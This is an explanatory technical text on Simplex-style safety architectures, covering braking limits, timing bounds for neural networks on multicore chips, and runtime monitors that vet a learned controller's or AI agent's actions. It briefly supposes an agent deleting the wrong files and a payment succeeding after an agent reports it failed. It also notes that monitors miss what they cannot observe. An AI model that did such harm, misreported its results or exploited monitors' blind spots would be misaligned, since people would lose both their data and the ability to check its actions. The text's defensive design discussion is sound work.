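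The takeover must also happen on time. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, criticise existing methods of designing backup controllers for leaving out such deadlines. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to respond, the car travels another 6.1 m and the limit rises to 48.9 m. The braking rate matters even more. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², the limit is 70 m even without a delay.

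Engineers also have to decide when to return control to the unverified program. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) recommends a minimum wait, because rapid switching between two stable controllers can make a machine unstable.

The Boeing 777 uses a similar arrangement. According to Sha, it has a sophisticated main flight controller and a simpler one based on the 747's, which had been in use for over 25 years. The main controller should keep the plane within the range of conditions that the simpler one can handle.

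### Neural networks on real processors

The running time of a simple neural network can be easy to bound. A layer with 100 inputs and 50 outputs performs 5,000 multiplications whatever the input is, because its loop bounds are fixed. If each multiplication and its addition together take at most 2 cycles, including fetching the numbers, the layer takes at most 10,000 cycles.

Larger networks usually need graphics processors or chips with several cores, where programs compete for memory. Suppose eight cores take turns using one memory, and each access takes 10 cycles. A core may then have to wait for the other seven, so its worst-case time per access rises to 80 cycles. For a program that makes 10,000 accesses, this adds 700,000 cycles to the bound, even if the program rarely waits. Developers who follow aviation guidance on multicore chips identify every way one program can slow another and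 verify that their remedies work.

The research institute IRT Saint Exupéry notes that simple processors are becoming rare, so engineers can't avoid this problem by choosing one. Wilhelm observes that a self-driving car would use a graphics processor controlled by an eight-core chip whose design goes against almost all of his group's advice on predictable timing. Manufacturers also seldom publish enough detail for outsiders to build a reliable timing model.

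A time bound applies to a particular program, so engineers have to derive it again if the program changes. EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning avoids part of this difficulty by covering only models that stop learning before approval. It would not cover a learner that kept rewriting itself in service, which Russell and Subramanian thought a small machine might have to do.

Engineers can't fully verify large learned models, so recent work often places these models inside a Simplex design. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose having a monitor check a learned controller's suggested actions before they are carried out. The monitor can block a single action or hand control to a verified controller, such as one that makes a drone hover.

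The monitor may itself depend on a learned component. If the braking car measures distance with a neural network that can be wrong by up to 5 m, the monitor has to add 5 m to its limit. But if the 5 m figure comes from tests, the guarantee is only as reliable as those tests. Zheng and colleagues make the same point about any threshold that engineers set by testing. They add that some safety conditions take too long to check or depend on things the monitor can't observe.

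A safety check that takes too long is dangerous. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes two ways to avoid this delay. Engineers can work out simple switching conditions in advance, which are quick to check but may be too cautious. Or the system can verify each series of commands at runtime and use a stored safe plan if verification doesn't finish in time. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to design a new switching rule for each system.

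### Time bounds for AI agents

An AI agent that reasons in text and uses software tools has no fixed control-flow graph, because it chooses its next step as it goes and may write and run new programs. The software around the agent can still impose limits. If the agent may write at most 10,000 tokens at no more than 30 ms each, and make at most 20 tool calls of no more than a minute each, it finishes within 25 minutes. Guaranteeing the 30 ms limit requires known hardware that the agent doesn't share unpredictably with others, which cloud services rarely provide. A tool may also continue working after the agent stops waiting, so a payment could go through after the agent has reported that it failed.

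A time bound also doesn't guarantee that the decision is good. The braking loop finishes within 171 cycles even if every number in its correction table is wrong. Similarly, an agent can meet its 25-minute deadline but delete the wrong files.

The Simplex design can help with some of these mistakes, because a small trusted program can block any deletion until it has backed up the file. This check works regardless of the agent's reason for deleting the file. Such a program is much harder to build for an agent that sends email, because a message can't be recalled and nobody has a formula for harmless messages like the one for a safe stopping distance.
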